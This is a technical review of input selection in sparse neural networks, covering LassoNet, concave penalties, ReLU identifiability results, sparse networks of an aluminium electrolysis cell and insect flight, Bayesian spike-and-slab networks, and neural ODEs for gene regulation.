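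The rule still allows inputs whose effects are purely nonlinear. Suppose y = x₁² and x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A direct weight on x₁ does not improve prediction, but a hidden-layer weight of 1 requires a direct weight of at least 0.1. The hidden units can then cancel the unwanted 0.1x₁. So a direct weight in LassoNet shows that an input has access to the hidden layer, but the size of the weight does not necessarily reflect a linear effect in the data.

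Lemhadri and colleagues first train the network without a penalty and then raise λ in small steps, producing networks with fewer and fewer inputs. Starting with few inputs and lowering λ gave worse predictions. On the Boston data with 13 added noise columns, the test error was lowest with 13 inputs, 12 of which were original predictors. Dinh and Ho cite an earlier LassoNet result of 11 original predictors and two noise columns, which they consider consistent with their own.

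LassoNet does not measure the statistical significance of the inputs it selects, and its developers recommend further testing. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) adapts LassoNet to repeated measurements of the same subjects.

### Penalties that level off

Luo and Halabi address excessive shrinkage without a second stage by applying a concave penalty to each input's norm. The penalty rises as steeply as group lasso near zero but levels off for larger norms. One such penalty, MCP, has a slope of λ − t/a at norm t until the slope reaches zero. The analyst chooses a. With λ = 0.1 and a = 3, the slope is 0.1 near zero, 0.05 at a norm of 0.15, and zero from 0.3 upwards.

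In the linear example with three inputs, weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂ would lie on the flat part of this penalty, so they would not shrink and there would be no error for x₃ to correct. However, a concave penalty adds local minima to a problem that already has many.

Luo and Halabi compared the penalties on a nonlinear target with four relevant and 16 irrelevant inputs. Group lasso shrank the relevant weights too much and kept more inputs, while MCP reduced this shrinkage. Like LassoNet, their method worked better when they started from a network with many inputs and gradually increased λ. When they started with few inputs and lowered λ, the network tended to keep the same inputs until it suddenly took in all of them.

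### Extensions to ReLU networks

Later proofs cover ReLU networks, but under different restrictions. Li, Wang and Ding (2023), in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, study networks with one hidden layer. Their method considers only networks whose training error is below a set limit and picks the one with the smallest L1 penalty on its first-layer weights. They prove that it approximately recovers the true weights, apart from the order of the units, even with far more inputs than examples.

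The number of examples it requires grows with only the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but with the 13th power of the number of hidden units, so doubling the units multiplies the requirement by 8,192. The inputs must be independent and normally distributed, the noise must be low, and no two units may have weights that point in nearly the same direction. Exact selection still requires a cut-off, and every relevant input's norm must be more than twice that cut-off. This result is therefore consistent with the observation that an L1 penalty by itself rarely removes an input.

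*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects inputs without training a network. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the method fills a table with the average of y·xᵢ·xⱼ for each pair of different inputs and the average of y·(xᵢ² − 1) for each single input. With unlimited data, every entry involving an irrelevant input is zero. If y = x₁x₂, for example, the entry for x₁ and x₂ is 1 and all entries involving x₃ are 0. The method then extracts the main patterns from the table and keeps the inputs whose contribution to them passes a cut-off.

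The approach works because the set of inputs with non-zero weights can be identifiable even when the weights themselves are not. However, the method does not detect every kind of effect. For example, if y = x₁, the average of x₁(x₁² − 1) is zero, so the table does not show the effect of x₁. The proof excludes such cases with a condition on the function's average curvature, which the two-unit ReLU network for y = x₁ does not satisfy.

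The basic version needs a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of inputs. With a preliminary screening step, the number needed is proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, ten of them relevant, these quantities are 1,000,000 and about 70, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

### Extensions to many inputs

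In genetics, a dataset may have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred examples, so a proof for a fixed number of inputs offers little reassurance. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) insert a table of weights B between the inputs and the rest of the network. Each column of B contains the weights leaving one input, and each row defines a weighted sum that the network can use. Group penalties on the columns remove inputs, and group penalties on the rows simultaneously remove unneeded sums.

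Tan and colleagues prove selection consistency even if the number of inputs grows exponentially with a power of the number of examples. The activation function is a power of ReLU, such as its square, which has no corner at zero. The guarantee requires every real effect to exceed a minimum strength. On data about Alzheimer's disease, they report a prediction error 30% lower than that of competing methods, including LassoNet. That comparison does not show which method found the right inputs.

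Choosing a cut-off remains a practical problem in some of the newest work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity*, use group lasso in networks that predict several outcomes at once, such as whether a patient has cancer and the level of a marker in the blood. They prove that the method selects the right inputs if the analyst discards those whose norms fall below a suitable cut-off. The theory does not specify the cut-off for a given dataset, so they ranked the inputs by norm instead in their simulations.

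With 100 inputs, 30 of them relevant, they counted how many relevant inputs were among the top 30. The average was 29.1 when each outcome depended on a single weighted sum of the inputs, but only 18.4 when the inputs had separate nonlinear effects. Picking 30 inputs at random would give an average of 9. The ranking was better than chance in both cases, but with separate nonlinear effects, more than a third of the top 30 were irrelevant on average, even though the researchers knew how many inputs to select.

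## One hundred sparse models of an aluminium electrolysis cell

With real data, nobody can be sure which inputs a method should have kept. Lundby and colleagues used a simulated smelting cell, whose equations show which inputs each output depends on, so the inputs kept by the 100 sparse networks can be checked against them. The networks largely kept the same inputs, including some that the equations do not contain.

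### The cell and the training data

In an electrolysis cell, alumina dissolves in a bath of molten cryolite, and an electric current turns the alumina into aluminium. A ledge of frozen cryolite protects the side wall from the highly corrosive bath. The simulator tracks eight quantities: the masses of the ledge, the metal and three substances in the bath (alumina, aluminium fluoride and cryolite), and the temperatures of the bath, the ledge and the wall. An operator has five controls: the alumina feed, the current, the fluoride feed, the tapping of metal and the distance between the electrodes. Each network takes all 13 numbers as inputs and predicts how fast each of the eight quantities changes.

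Some of the equations are simple. The alumina in the bath changes at the rate

alumina feed − 0.00000017 × current

Others are nonlinear. With the ledge at its starting mass of 3,260 kg, the ledge grows at the rate

0.0115 × (g − ledge temperature) − 0.18 × (bath temperature − g)

where g is the temperature at which cryolite freezes, which depends on the mixture in the bath. The factor 0.0115 itself changes as the ledge gains or loses mass.

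Every simulation started with the same ledge mass and three temperatures, but the starting amounts of material in the bath varied slightly and the controls changed at random. Each ran for 1,000 steps of 30 seconds. The networks predicted the average rate of change over each step. They had three hidden layers of 15, 14 and 12 ReLU units, with an L1 penalty on every layer. On average, 93% of the weights disappeared, leaving about six units per hidden layer.

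### Which inputs the networks kept

Each column of the table represents one output, the rate of change of the quantity named in its heading. The numbers show how many of the 100 networks kept each input, and bold marks the inputs in the true equation.

| Input | Ledge mass | Alumina | Fluoride | Cryolite | Metal | Bath temp. | Ledge temp. | Wall temp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge mass (x₁) | **86** | 1 | 1 | **86** | 2 | **100** | **99** | **100** |
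| Alumina (x₂) | **100** | 2 | 2 | **100** | 1 | **100** | **100** | 100 |
| Fluoride (x₃) | **100** | 2 | 2 | **100** | 0 | **93** | **100** | 87 |
| Cryolite (x₄) | **100** | 0 | 0 | **100** | 0 | **87** | **100** | 87 |
| Metal (x₅) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bath temp. (x₆) | **100** | 2 | 2 | **100** | 1 | **100** | **100** | 87 |
| Ledge temp. (x₇) | **22** | 1 | 1 | **21** | 1 | **7** | **89** | **89** |
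| Wall temp. (x₈) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 87 | **100** | **100** |
| Alumina feed (u₁) | 100 | **100** | **100** | **100** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Current (u₂) | 4 | **0** | 0 | 4 | **1** | **100** | 18 | 18 |
| Fluoride feed (u₃) | 2 | 0 | **100** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Metal tapping (u₄) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **100** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Electrode distance (u₅) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | **100** | 18 | 18 |

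Each input was kept by either at most 22 of the 100 networks or at least 86. Accepting every input in the higher group finds 32 of the 37 true inputs, but 11 of the 43 accepted inputs are false. Even among the 31 inputs that all 100 networks kept, 6 are false.

The missing inputs are just as misleading. No network kept the electric current as an input for alumina, and only one kept it for metal. An engineer relying on these diagrams would conclude that the current does not affect how much aluminium the cell produces.

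### Why the false inputs survive and true ones vanish

The simulator's constants show why the wall temperature could substitute for the ledge temperature, as Lundby and colleagues suggest it did. At the starting ledge mass, the wall temperature closes 63% of any gap to its new equilibrium in about 23 minutes, while each simulation lasts more than eight hours. The ledge temperature is also easy to omit when predicting ledge growth, because a one-degree change in it has only a sixteenth of the direct effect of a one-degree change in the bath temperature.

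The alumina feed has a different explanation. It changes the composition of the bath, which changes the freezing temperature and so the growth of the ledge. All of this can happen between two measurements. A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate c·x₂, and x₂ changes at the rate u. If u stays constant for T seconds, the average value of x₂ over that time is its starting value plus uT/2. The average rate of change of x₁ is therefore

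c·x₂ + (cT/2)·u

With T = 30, the coefficient of the alumina feed u is 15c, although u does not appear in the equation for the instantaneous rate of change of x₁. The training target is the change over 30 seconds, so a network would have to use u to predict it perfectly. Lundby and colleagues note that a shorter sampling interval might have helped. In the simplified case, sampling every 10 seconds cuts the coefficient to 5c.

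The same delay gives the wall temperature a small real effect on the 30-second change in ledge mass, because the wall cools the ledge. Based on the simulator's constants, this effect is only about 0.3% as large as the ledge temperature's. An effect that small can hardly explain why every network kept the wall temperature while 78 dropped the ledge temperature, so substitution is the better explanation here.

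The researchers think the networks dropped the current because the constant that multiplies it is tiny. In the simulations the current ranges from 7,000 to 21,000, so its contribution to the alumina equation varies by at most 0.0012 either side of its average. The random part of the alumina feed alone varies by up to 2 in either direction. A weight on the current would therefore barely reduce the error, and a bias could account for the current's average effect. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help, because the contribution itself is small. Lundby and colleagues also blame a tiny constant, perhaps together with the starting weights, for the 14 networks that dropped the ledge mass when predicting its growth. However, that constant is in a denominator, where a small value makes the effect larger.

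The equation for the wall temperature contains only three inputs, yet at least 87 networks also kept five others. The most common structure for this output was identical to that for the ledge temperature, and Lundby and colleagues suggest that the two outputs share weights because they are highly correlated. An L1 penalty encourages sharing because connecting an output to an existing hidden unit adds one weight, while a new unit needs its own incoming weights. Any input to the shared unit then appears connected to every output that uses it. Sharing may also help explain why the alumina feed appears in the ledge-mass output. Cryolite that freezes onto the ledge leaves the bath, so the cryolite equation is the ledge-mass equation with its sign reversed, plus a term for the feed. The table's columns for these two outputs are the same except for one network.

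### Nonlinear equations, linear networks

In 63 of the 100 networks, the part that predicts ledge growth has one unit in each hidden layer. This part computes a weighted sum of the inputs as long as those units are switched on. The next two most common structures also reduce to a weighted sum, and together the three account for 86 networks. The most common structures for cryolite and for all three temperatures are linear as well, although the true equations are nonlinear. Lundby and colleagues think the penalty may have been too strong for the networks to learn the nonlinear part.

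This creates another way for an irrelevant input to survive. If y = x₁² and x₁ varies between 0 and 1, a linear model cannot reproduce the curve, so an irrelevant input that tracks x₁² more closely than x₁ does will improve the fit. The surviving inputs may therefore be those that help a linear model approximate the cell, which are not necessarily the inputs in its equations.

### What agreement between runs can show

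Lundby and colleagues trained 100 networks because a structure that changed with the starting weights would not be worth interpreting. Repeating the training is a sensible way to check for this, but all the networks had the same sampling interval, penalty and correlations in their data, so an error caused by any of these can appear in every run.

In the earlier lasso example with three inputs, the penalised error had a single minimum, which put a small weight on the irrelevant x₃. A hundred training runs would all have kept x₃, whatever their starting weights, and their agreement would have shown only that training reliably finds the minimum.

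Disagreement is more informative, because if networks that predict equally well keep different inputs, none of their diagrams can be the only correct one. Such disagreement is common when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper on rankings of input importance, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, retraining from a new random seed could change which input ranked first. The wall and ledge temperatures are also correlated, but nearly all the networks kept the same one. Correlation produces disagreement only when neither input has a consistent advantage in training.

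*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews attempts to break language models' internal activity into simpler features, and reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across random seeds. It recommends publishing the share that stays the same, but treats whether the features are the true ones as a separate problem.

Varying the data is a stronger test than varying the starting weights. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) repeats a selection method on random subsamples and keeps the inputs it often selects. Under certain conditions, this limits the expected number of false selections. It protects against quirks of one sample, but every subsample of the smelting data would contain the same link between wall and ledge. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) states its guarantees in terms of how likely the underlying method is to select each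 input, rather than dividing inputs into "signal" and "noise". By that standard, keeping the wall temperature would not count as an error, because the method selects it almost every time.

A more direct test would use the simulator to separate the two temperatures by starting the wall 20 degrees cooler and leaving everything else unchanged. According to the equation, the ledge would at first grow at the same rate as before. A network that relied on the wall temperature would predict a different rate.

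### Better forecasts without the right inputs

The sparse networks were useful despite these errors. An operating cell is rarely measured, so a model has to forecast many steps ahead. It predicts the change over one step, adds it to the current state and uses the result as its next input. Over long horizons, the sparse networks had a lower median error than dense ones at every training-set size. Their forecasts drifted slowly away from the true values, while those of some dense networks suddenly diverged.

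A dense ReLU network divides the input space into a huge number of regions, many of which contain no training data. A forecast that enters one of these can go badly wrong. A nearly linear network has few such regions, which probably explains much of its stability, and this advantage does not depend on having the right inputs. The test simulations also came from the same set-up as the training data, so the wall temperature remained a good substitute for the ledge temperature, though it might not be if someone insulated the wall.

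The strongest penalty, which produced the 93% reduction in weights, made predictions over shorter horizons less accurate when training data were plentiful. With 200,000 training examples and forecasts of 200 steps, networks trained with this penalty had about seven times the median error of dense networks. A penalty 100 times weaker gave half the error of the dense networks.

In a follow-up study, *Sparse neural networks with skip-connections for identification of aluminum electrolysis cell*, Lundby, Robinson and colleagues (2023) added skip connections, which carry the inputs directly to later layers as well as to the first. They trained ten networks of each type and tested each on 100 simulations. With the smallest training set, 3 of the 1,000 longest forecasts from sparse skip networks diverged, compared with 41% from dense networks without skip connections. Sparse skip networks were also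 up to ten times as accurate over long horizons.

The new simulations used 10-second steps and varied the starting temperatures of the ledge and the wall. Both changes should make it easier to identify the right inputs, but the study reports only accuracy and stability, so it is unknown whether the false connections disappeared. Skip connections also make a diagram harder to read, because an input can reach the output through any of several layers.

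### Flight controllers that all lost the same input

Zahn, Bustamante and colleagues (2022) report an even more uniform result for a simulated hawkmoth in *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller for insect flight*. They trained 1,320 networks to work out which forces would move the moth from one state to another in 20 milliseconds, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained. For 858 of the networks, 93% was the highest sparsity that kept the error below a chosen limit of 0.001. All 858 had lost every connection from the same input, the initial rotation speed of the head and thorax.

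Chance cannot explain this, because each input began with 400 connections. If pruning had kept a random 7% of them, the probability of a given input losing all 400 would be about 1 in 4 trillion. The pruned networks do not use this input and predict well without it, but it may still be relevant to the moth's flight.

The equations of motion are known, and come from the model in *Abdominal Movements in Insect Flight Reshape the Role of Non-Aerodynamic Structures* (Bustamante, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022). They give the motion that results from given forces, but the networks solve the reverse problem, and there is no ready formula for that problem from which to read off the necessary inputs. Zahn and colleagues interpret the missing input as a sign of redundancy in the flight model, and note that the angles of the two body parts are coupled.

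Counting the random numbers behind each training example supports their interpretation. The researchers drew six numbers for the moth's starting motion and three for its controls, and the simulator calculated the rest. The networks received the six starting values and four final ones: the moth's horizontal and vertical position and the angles of its two body parts. These ten inputs depend on only nine random numbers, so nine of the inputs are generally enough to work out the tenth. Without the starting rotation speed, the networks have four final values from which to find four unknowns (that speed and the three controls).

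The lost input is therefore redundant but still relevant, because changing the starting rotation changes the flight. The count doesn't explain why the networks dropped this input and not another. It allows for only one spare input, but the rotation speed of the abdomen also kept at most two connections in each network. Removing both inputs would normally lose some information, though perhaps too little to push the error above the limit.

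Bustamante and colleagues also describe a version of the moth with a fourth control, a torque from the wings. Training on that version would test the redundancy explanation, because the ten inputs would then depend on ten random numbers. If the networks kept the rotation speed of the head and thorax, that would support the explanation. If they still dropped it, the effect of that speed over 20 milliseconds may be too small to matter.

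### Similar wiring patterns

The agreement extends beyond the inputs. *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (Zahn, Daniel and Kutz, 2025) examined 350 flight networks for motifs, small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would predict. After removing connections from units that no longer received any input, the researchers compared each network with 1,000 random ones with the same number of units and connections in every layer. At 98% sparsity, chains of connections through successive layers were much rarer than in the random networks, while patterns in which several connections met at one unit, or spread out from one, were much more common. The differences typically exceeded ten standard deviations, and the 350 networks resembled one another.

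These patterns may not reveal how the networks control flight, because pruning that concentrates connections on a few units produces many pairs of connections that converge on the same unit, whatever the task. Ten connections form 20 such pairs if five end at each of two units, and none if each ends at a different unit. Zahn, Daniel and Kutz do not settle how wiring relates to function, and propose comparing magnitude pruning with random pruning. All 350 networks had the same task and the same pruning method, so either could explain their similarity.

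## Bayesian sparse networks with correlated inputs

Lundby and colleagues trained 100 networks to see how consistently each connection survived. A Bayesian neural network instead estimates a probability for each connection during a single training run. Høyheim and colleagues developed a method of this kind and tested it on problems where they controlled how strongly an irrelevant input was correlated with a relevant one.

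### A switch on every weight

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, rather than the single number an ordinary network has. The distribution is wide if many values fit the data about equally well. The analyst chooses a prior distribution before seeing the data, then uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

In a latent binary Bayesian network, every weight also has a switch that is either on or off. Høyheim and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior:

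p(w) = (1 − ψ) · δ₀(w) + ψ · N(w; 0, τ²)

The switch is on with probability ψ, and the weight is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, which is the slab. Otherwise the switch is off and the weight is exactly zero, which is the spike δ₀. The analyst chooses ψ and τ.

A network with 1,544 weights has 2¹⁵⁴⁴ on-off patterns, too many to examine. Høyheim and colleagues therefore approximate the posterior with a mean, a standard deviation and an inclusion probability (the probability that the weight is switched on) for each weight. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the data while keeping the distributions close to the prior. The researchers then keep only the weights with inclusion probabilities above 0.5, which form the "median probability model".

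The prior penalizes every connection. If ψ = 0.001, switching a weight on for certain is worthwhile only if it makes the training data at least 1,000 times more probable. A weight on a dead end or an always-black pixel has no effect on the predictions, so at the optimum its inclusion probability equals ψ and the 0.5 cut-off removes it. Weights that cancel each other are also at a disadvantage, because training varies each weight at random, which makes the cancellation inexact.

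The simpler version of the method treats all weights as independent in the posterior. The other version uses normalising flows, a technique for building complicated distributions out of simple ones, to link the sizes of weights within a layer. The switches are independent in both versions.

### Skip connections and active paths

Høyheim and colleagues add skip connections from the inputs to every later hidden layer and to the output. A network for y = x₁ + x₂ then needs only two weights, both leading straight to the output, and pruning can remove all the hidden units.

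An active path, the unbroken chain of surviving connections from an input to the output, can therefore bypass the hidden units. As in the calculation of effective sparsity, the researchers count only the weights on active paths. They exclude chains that carry only a bias because they want to know how the inputs behave, and because a single bias could replace the whole chain.

The lengths of the active paths show how much of the network's depth is in use. If every path has length 1, the network has become a linear model. This happened on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. The simpler version kept a median of 4 of the original 5,580 weights, all connecting inputs directly to the output, and classified 96.5% of test cases correctly. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that the true relationship may be linear.

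A network can become linear even when the data contain useful nonlinear patterns. On photographs of happy, surprised and neutral faces, both versions also became linear, with about 24 weights and accuracies of 58% to 60%. A Bayesian network with a different prior kept about 3,400 weights, used its hidden layers and reached 68%, which shows that the linear networks missed useful nonlinear patterns.

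### Explaining a single prediction

If the hidden units are ReLU units, an exact explanation of each prediction is available. Small changes to an example almost always leave every unit on or off as it was, and the output is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Consider

f = 2x₁ + 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1 the hidden unit is on, so f = 5x₁ − 3x₂. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.6 the unit is off, so f = 2x₁ and the coefficient of x₂ is 0. Høyheim and colleagues prove that these coefficients equal the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which standard training software can compute directly. A coefficient of zero means only that the input has no effect near that example.

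The coefficients were the same for three different examples in a ReLU network trained on a linear problem. In a network that estimated the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from their measurements, the coefficient for shucked meat weight differed between the three animals shown.

Each weight has a distribution, so the researchers can draw many sets of weights and report a range for each coefficient. But they keep the on-off pattern fixed across draws, so the range leaves out uncertainty about whether an input belongs in the network at all. That may be the main uncertainty when two inputs could replace each other.

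### Mixing an irrelevant input with a relevant one

In the controlled test, Høyheim and colleagues drew four inputs independently from between −10 and 10. They then replaced x₃ with a mixture

x₃ = ρx₁ + (1 − ρ)u

where u is the original value of x₃. They set the share ρ to 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives correlations between x₃ and x₁ of about 0, 0.11, 0.71 and 0.99.

In the linear problem, the networks had to predict whether x₁ + x₂, plus a little noise, was above its median. In the nonlinear problem, the sum was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁² + x₂². In both problems, x₃ and x₄ are irrelevant and add no information once x₁ and x₂ are known. The researchers trained each type of network ten times on 64,000 examples. For comparison, they also trained networks with the same skip connections, an L1 penalty and the cut-off of 0.005.

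All three types of network kept x₁ and x₂ in every run and never kept x₄. The table shows the share of runs in which they kept x₃.

| Problem | Network | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bayesian, independent weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Linear | Bayesian, with flows | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | L1 penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nonlinear | Bayesian, independent weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
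| Nonlinear | Bayesian, with flows | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nonlinear | L1 penalty | 0% | 10% | 60% | 100% |

Høyheim and colleagues conclude that their method identifies the true inputs at higher correlations, where the L1 network struggles. The nonlinear results at ρ = 0.5 support this. But on the linear problem at the same ρ, the L1 network identified the true inputs in every run, while the Bayesian network with flows never did. At ρ = 0.9, every network kept x₃, although median accuracy was above 99% on both problems.

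Networks with fewer weights did not always select better inputs. On the linear problem, the Bayesian networks used two weights, or three if they kept x₃, while the L1 networks typically used eight or nine. On the nonlinear problem, the L1 networks were smaller, with medians of 30 to 37 weights compared with 45 to 85 for the Bayesian networks, but they kept x₃ more often.

The Bayesian networks' accuracy on the linear problem also limits how much they can have relied on x₃. At ρ = 0.9, any weight on x₃ brings in some of the random value u, which no other input can cancel. If x₁ and x₃ had equal weights, the network would misclassify about 1.3% of examples. The actual error was about 0.1%, so the weight on x₃ was probably no more than about 5% of the weight on x₂. Although the diagram shows three surviving inputs, the network gets nearly all its information from x₁ and x₂.

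Even that small weight is hard to justify under the prior. Since x₃ adds nothing once x₁ is known, including it should not make the data 1,000 times more probable. The starting values may partly explain the weight, because every connection from an input began with an inclusion probability of 99.3%. But the connections from x₄ began with the same probability, and training always removed them.

Høyheim and colleagues also fitted Bayesian linear models without hidden units. On the nonlinear problem these models were only about 56% accurate. At ρ = 0.9 they always kept two inputs, x₂ and either x₁ or x₃. The version with independent weights kept x₁ in five of the ten runs and x₃ in the other five, and the version with flows split six to four. A single run would have shown one of x₁ and x₃ as included and the other as excluded, with no sign that another run might reverse them.

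MNIST is a larger test of prediction, but it can't test selection because nobody knows which pixels are relevant. The Bayesian network with flows kept a median of about 890 of its 1.3 million weights and reached about 97% accuracy. An L1 network with about 1,090 weights reached only 90.6%. With a weaker penalty, the L1 network reached 98.4% but used about 12,300 weights.

### How the settings affect the result

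Høyheim and colleagues used different settings for the linear and nonlinear problems. On the linear problem, connections from hidden units started with inclusion probabilities below 0.1%, so training began close to a linear model. On the nonlinear problem, these connections started at about 1% in the simpler version and above 98% in the version with flows. The experiments therefore do not show that one fixed set-up can detect whether a problem is linear.

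They tested the effect of the starting values on the abalone data by training one network for each of several ranges. In the simpler version, higher starting probabilities led to better predictions and more surviving weights. The version with flows showed no clear pattern. The data were the same throughout, so which connections survived depended partly on the starting values.

The slab was also wider for the nonlinear problem, with a standard deviation of 30, compared with 2.5 for the linear one. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) reports that inclusion probabilities fall as the slab gets wider. A wide slab spreads its probability over very large weights, which leaves less for moderate ones. At a weight of 1, the wider slab's density is about 11 times lower than the narrower one's, so the same evidence gives less support for switching the weight on.

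The prior probability that an input keeps at least one connection is also very different from the prior probability that a single weight is on. In the test networks, each input has 81 outgoing connections, with 20 to each of four hidden layers and one to the output. With ψ = 0.001, the setting for the linear problem, the chance that at least one of them is on is about 8%. On the nonlinear problem, ψ was 0.01 for the simpler version and 0.05 for the version with flows, which raises the chance to 56% and 98%. Most inputs can therefore be expected to keep a connection under the prior, even when each weight is very likely to be removed.

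### When either input would do

An approximation that treats the switches as independent cannot represent "either x₁ or x₃, but not both". *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (Li, Golub and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two inputs is included, each with probability ½. Two independent switches with the same inclusion probabilities would give a probability of ¼ to each of the four combinations, although including both inputs or neither should have probability 0.

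Training usually avoids this mistake but makes a different one, which is to include one input almost certainly and exclude the other. Suppose the exact posterior gives 49.5% to x₁ alone, 49.5% to x₃ alone, 0.5% to both and 0.5% to neither. Each input then has an exact inclusion probability of 50%. Training measures how far the approximation is from the posterior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The form used here heavily penalises giving probability to combinations that are unlikely under the posterior. The divergence is 1.61 for two independent switches at 50%, but only 0.68 for switches at 99% and 1%, which is close to the lowest value that independent switches can reach.

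After training, one input would therefore have an inclusion probability close to one and the other a probability close to zero. Which input is kept depends on chance and the starting values. The linear models that kept x₁ in about half the runs and x₃ in the others behaved much like this. Their inclusion probabilities measured how firmly each run had settled on one input, which was more firmly than the data justified.

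Li and colleagues address the problem by averaging several approximations, each with its own set of independent switches. One approximation can include only x₁ and another only x₃. They tested this on linear regression with ten inputs, where they could calculate the exact posterior by going through all 1,024 combinations of inputs. Their method reduced the error in the inclusion probabilities on all 250 datasets.

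The improvement was smaller when the correlation was higher. In datasets with two groups of three correlated inputs, about 65% of the probability was still on the wrong combinations of those inputs when the correlation within each group was 0.99. The better approximations did not generally predict better, so predictive accuracy would not have revealed the errors.

Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, keep the independent switches but change the training objective. The new objective scores groups of randomly drawn on-off patterns together, which makes training less likely to settle on one explanation. They prove that, under certain conditions, each inclusion probability approaches its exact value as the groups grow, though halving the bound on the error can take groups 16 times as large.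 In simulations with 30 and 1,000 inputs and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring inputs, the new objective gave more accurate inclusion probabilities than the standard one.

Both studies concern linear regression, and neither shows that its remedy would work in a neural network. Even accurate inclusion probabilities for individual inputs don't show whether two inputs tend to be included together. If x₁ and x₃ each have a 50% inclusion probability, the posterior could favour models with exactly one of them, or it could be split between models with both and models with neither.

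When inputs are correlated, the 0.5 cut-off can remove a whole group of useful ones. Suppose x₁ has two exact copies, and the posterior gives probability 0.32 to including each of the three alone and 0.04 to including none. The probability that at least one belongs in the model is 0.96, but the rule drops all three because each has a probability of only 0.32. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) analyses exact copies in linear regression and finds that the rule always keeps all of them or none. With a prior that accounts for the correlation between inputs, the best single model for prediction includes at least one copy whenever the probability that at least one belongs exceeds 0.5.

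Barbieri and colleagues find that even when inputs are correlated, the rule usually loses little predictive accuracy, and less than choosing the single most probable model does. However, the cut-off is justified in theory because it gives the best predictions under certain conditions, not because it identifies which inputs generate the target.

### When many networks are equivalent

Hidden units create a further difficulty because they are interchangeable. Suppose exactly one of the 20 units in a layer must receive x₁ for the network to represent the right function. The prior is the same for every unit and the data cannot distinguish them, so the exact posterior gives each of the 20 connections an inclusion probability of 5%. The 0.5 cut-off would remove them all, even though x₁ is certain to be connected to one of the units.

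The approximate method avoids this because training settles on one arrangement and gives that unit's connection a probability close to 100%. This tendency to settle on one solution makes the network diagram readable, but it also hides x₃ as an alternative to x₁ when the two are nearly identical. An inclusion probability of 99% for a connection to a particular hidden unit is meaningful only within the arrangement that this training run happened to reach. Direct connections from inputs to outputs do not have this problem, which is an advantage of the skip design.

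*Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) and *Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) both deal with the ambiguity by choosing one representative from each set of networks that differ only in the order of their units, the signs of their weights or their scale. They convert every network to its representative before calculating inclusion probabilities. Finding the right structure then means matching the true network's representative.

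Another option is to assess whole inputs, since reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not change which inputs have active paths. One could draw many on-off patterns from a trained network and count how often an input has a path to the output. But switches that have no effect on the output would still be on in some draws and distort this count. In the MNIST network each pixel has 1,210 outgoing connections, so with ψ = 0.01, about 12 of an always-black pixel's connections would be on in a typical draw. The 0.5 cut-off removes all of them, but the count could still make the pixel look relevant. Giving each input a single switch, much as group lasso gives it a single penalty, would produce one probability per input.

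## Recovering gene regulation and other dynamics from sparse networks

A gene's activity depends partly on transcription factors, proteins that bind near the gene and raise or lower its output. Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors and up to 20,000 genes they could act on, but each gene is thought to respond to only a few. Biologists want to infer which factors affect each gene from measurements of gene activity over time, and training a sparse network on these measurements seems a natural way to do it.

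The usual choice is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. Like the smelting-cell networks, it takes the current state of a system and returns the rate at which each variable changes. A numerical solver uses these rates to compute the system's path in small steps, and training adjusts the weights until the path fits the measurements closely. Every variable is both an input and an output, so the links that survive pruning can be drawn as arrows between variables, which seem to show which variables drive which others.

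### Few weights or few links

*Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Aliee, Richter and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes weight sparsity, where few weights are nonzero, from feature sparsity, where each output depends on few inputs. Pruning can produce high weight sparsity without any feature sparsity.

Take a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. It has 32 weights and 16 possible links from an input to an output. Two ways of pruning it keep eight weights each:

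- In a hub network, all four inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds all four outputs.
- In a parallel network, each input feeds its own hidden unit, which feeds one output.

Both networks have lost 75% of their weights. The parallel network has also lost 12 of its 16 input-output links, but in the hub network every input still reaches every output.

An L0 penalty, which counts nonzero weights, is 8 for both networks. Aliee and colleagues propose a penalty called PathReg that counts paths instead. Each weight has a gate, a random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight and can be exactly 0. If q is the probability that a gate is not 0, the penalty for a network with one hidden layer is

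sum over all paths of q(input → hidden unit) × q(hidden unit → output)

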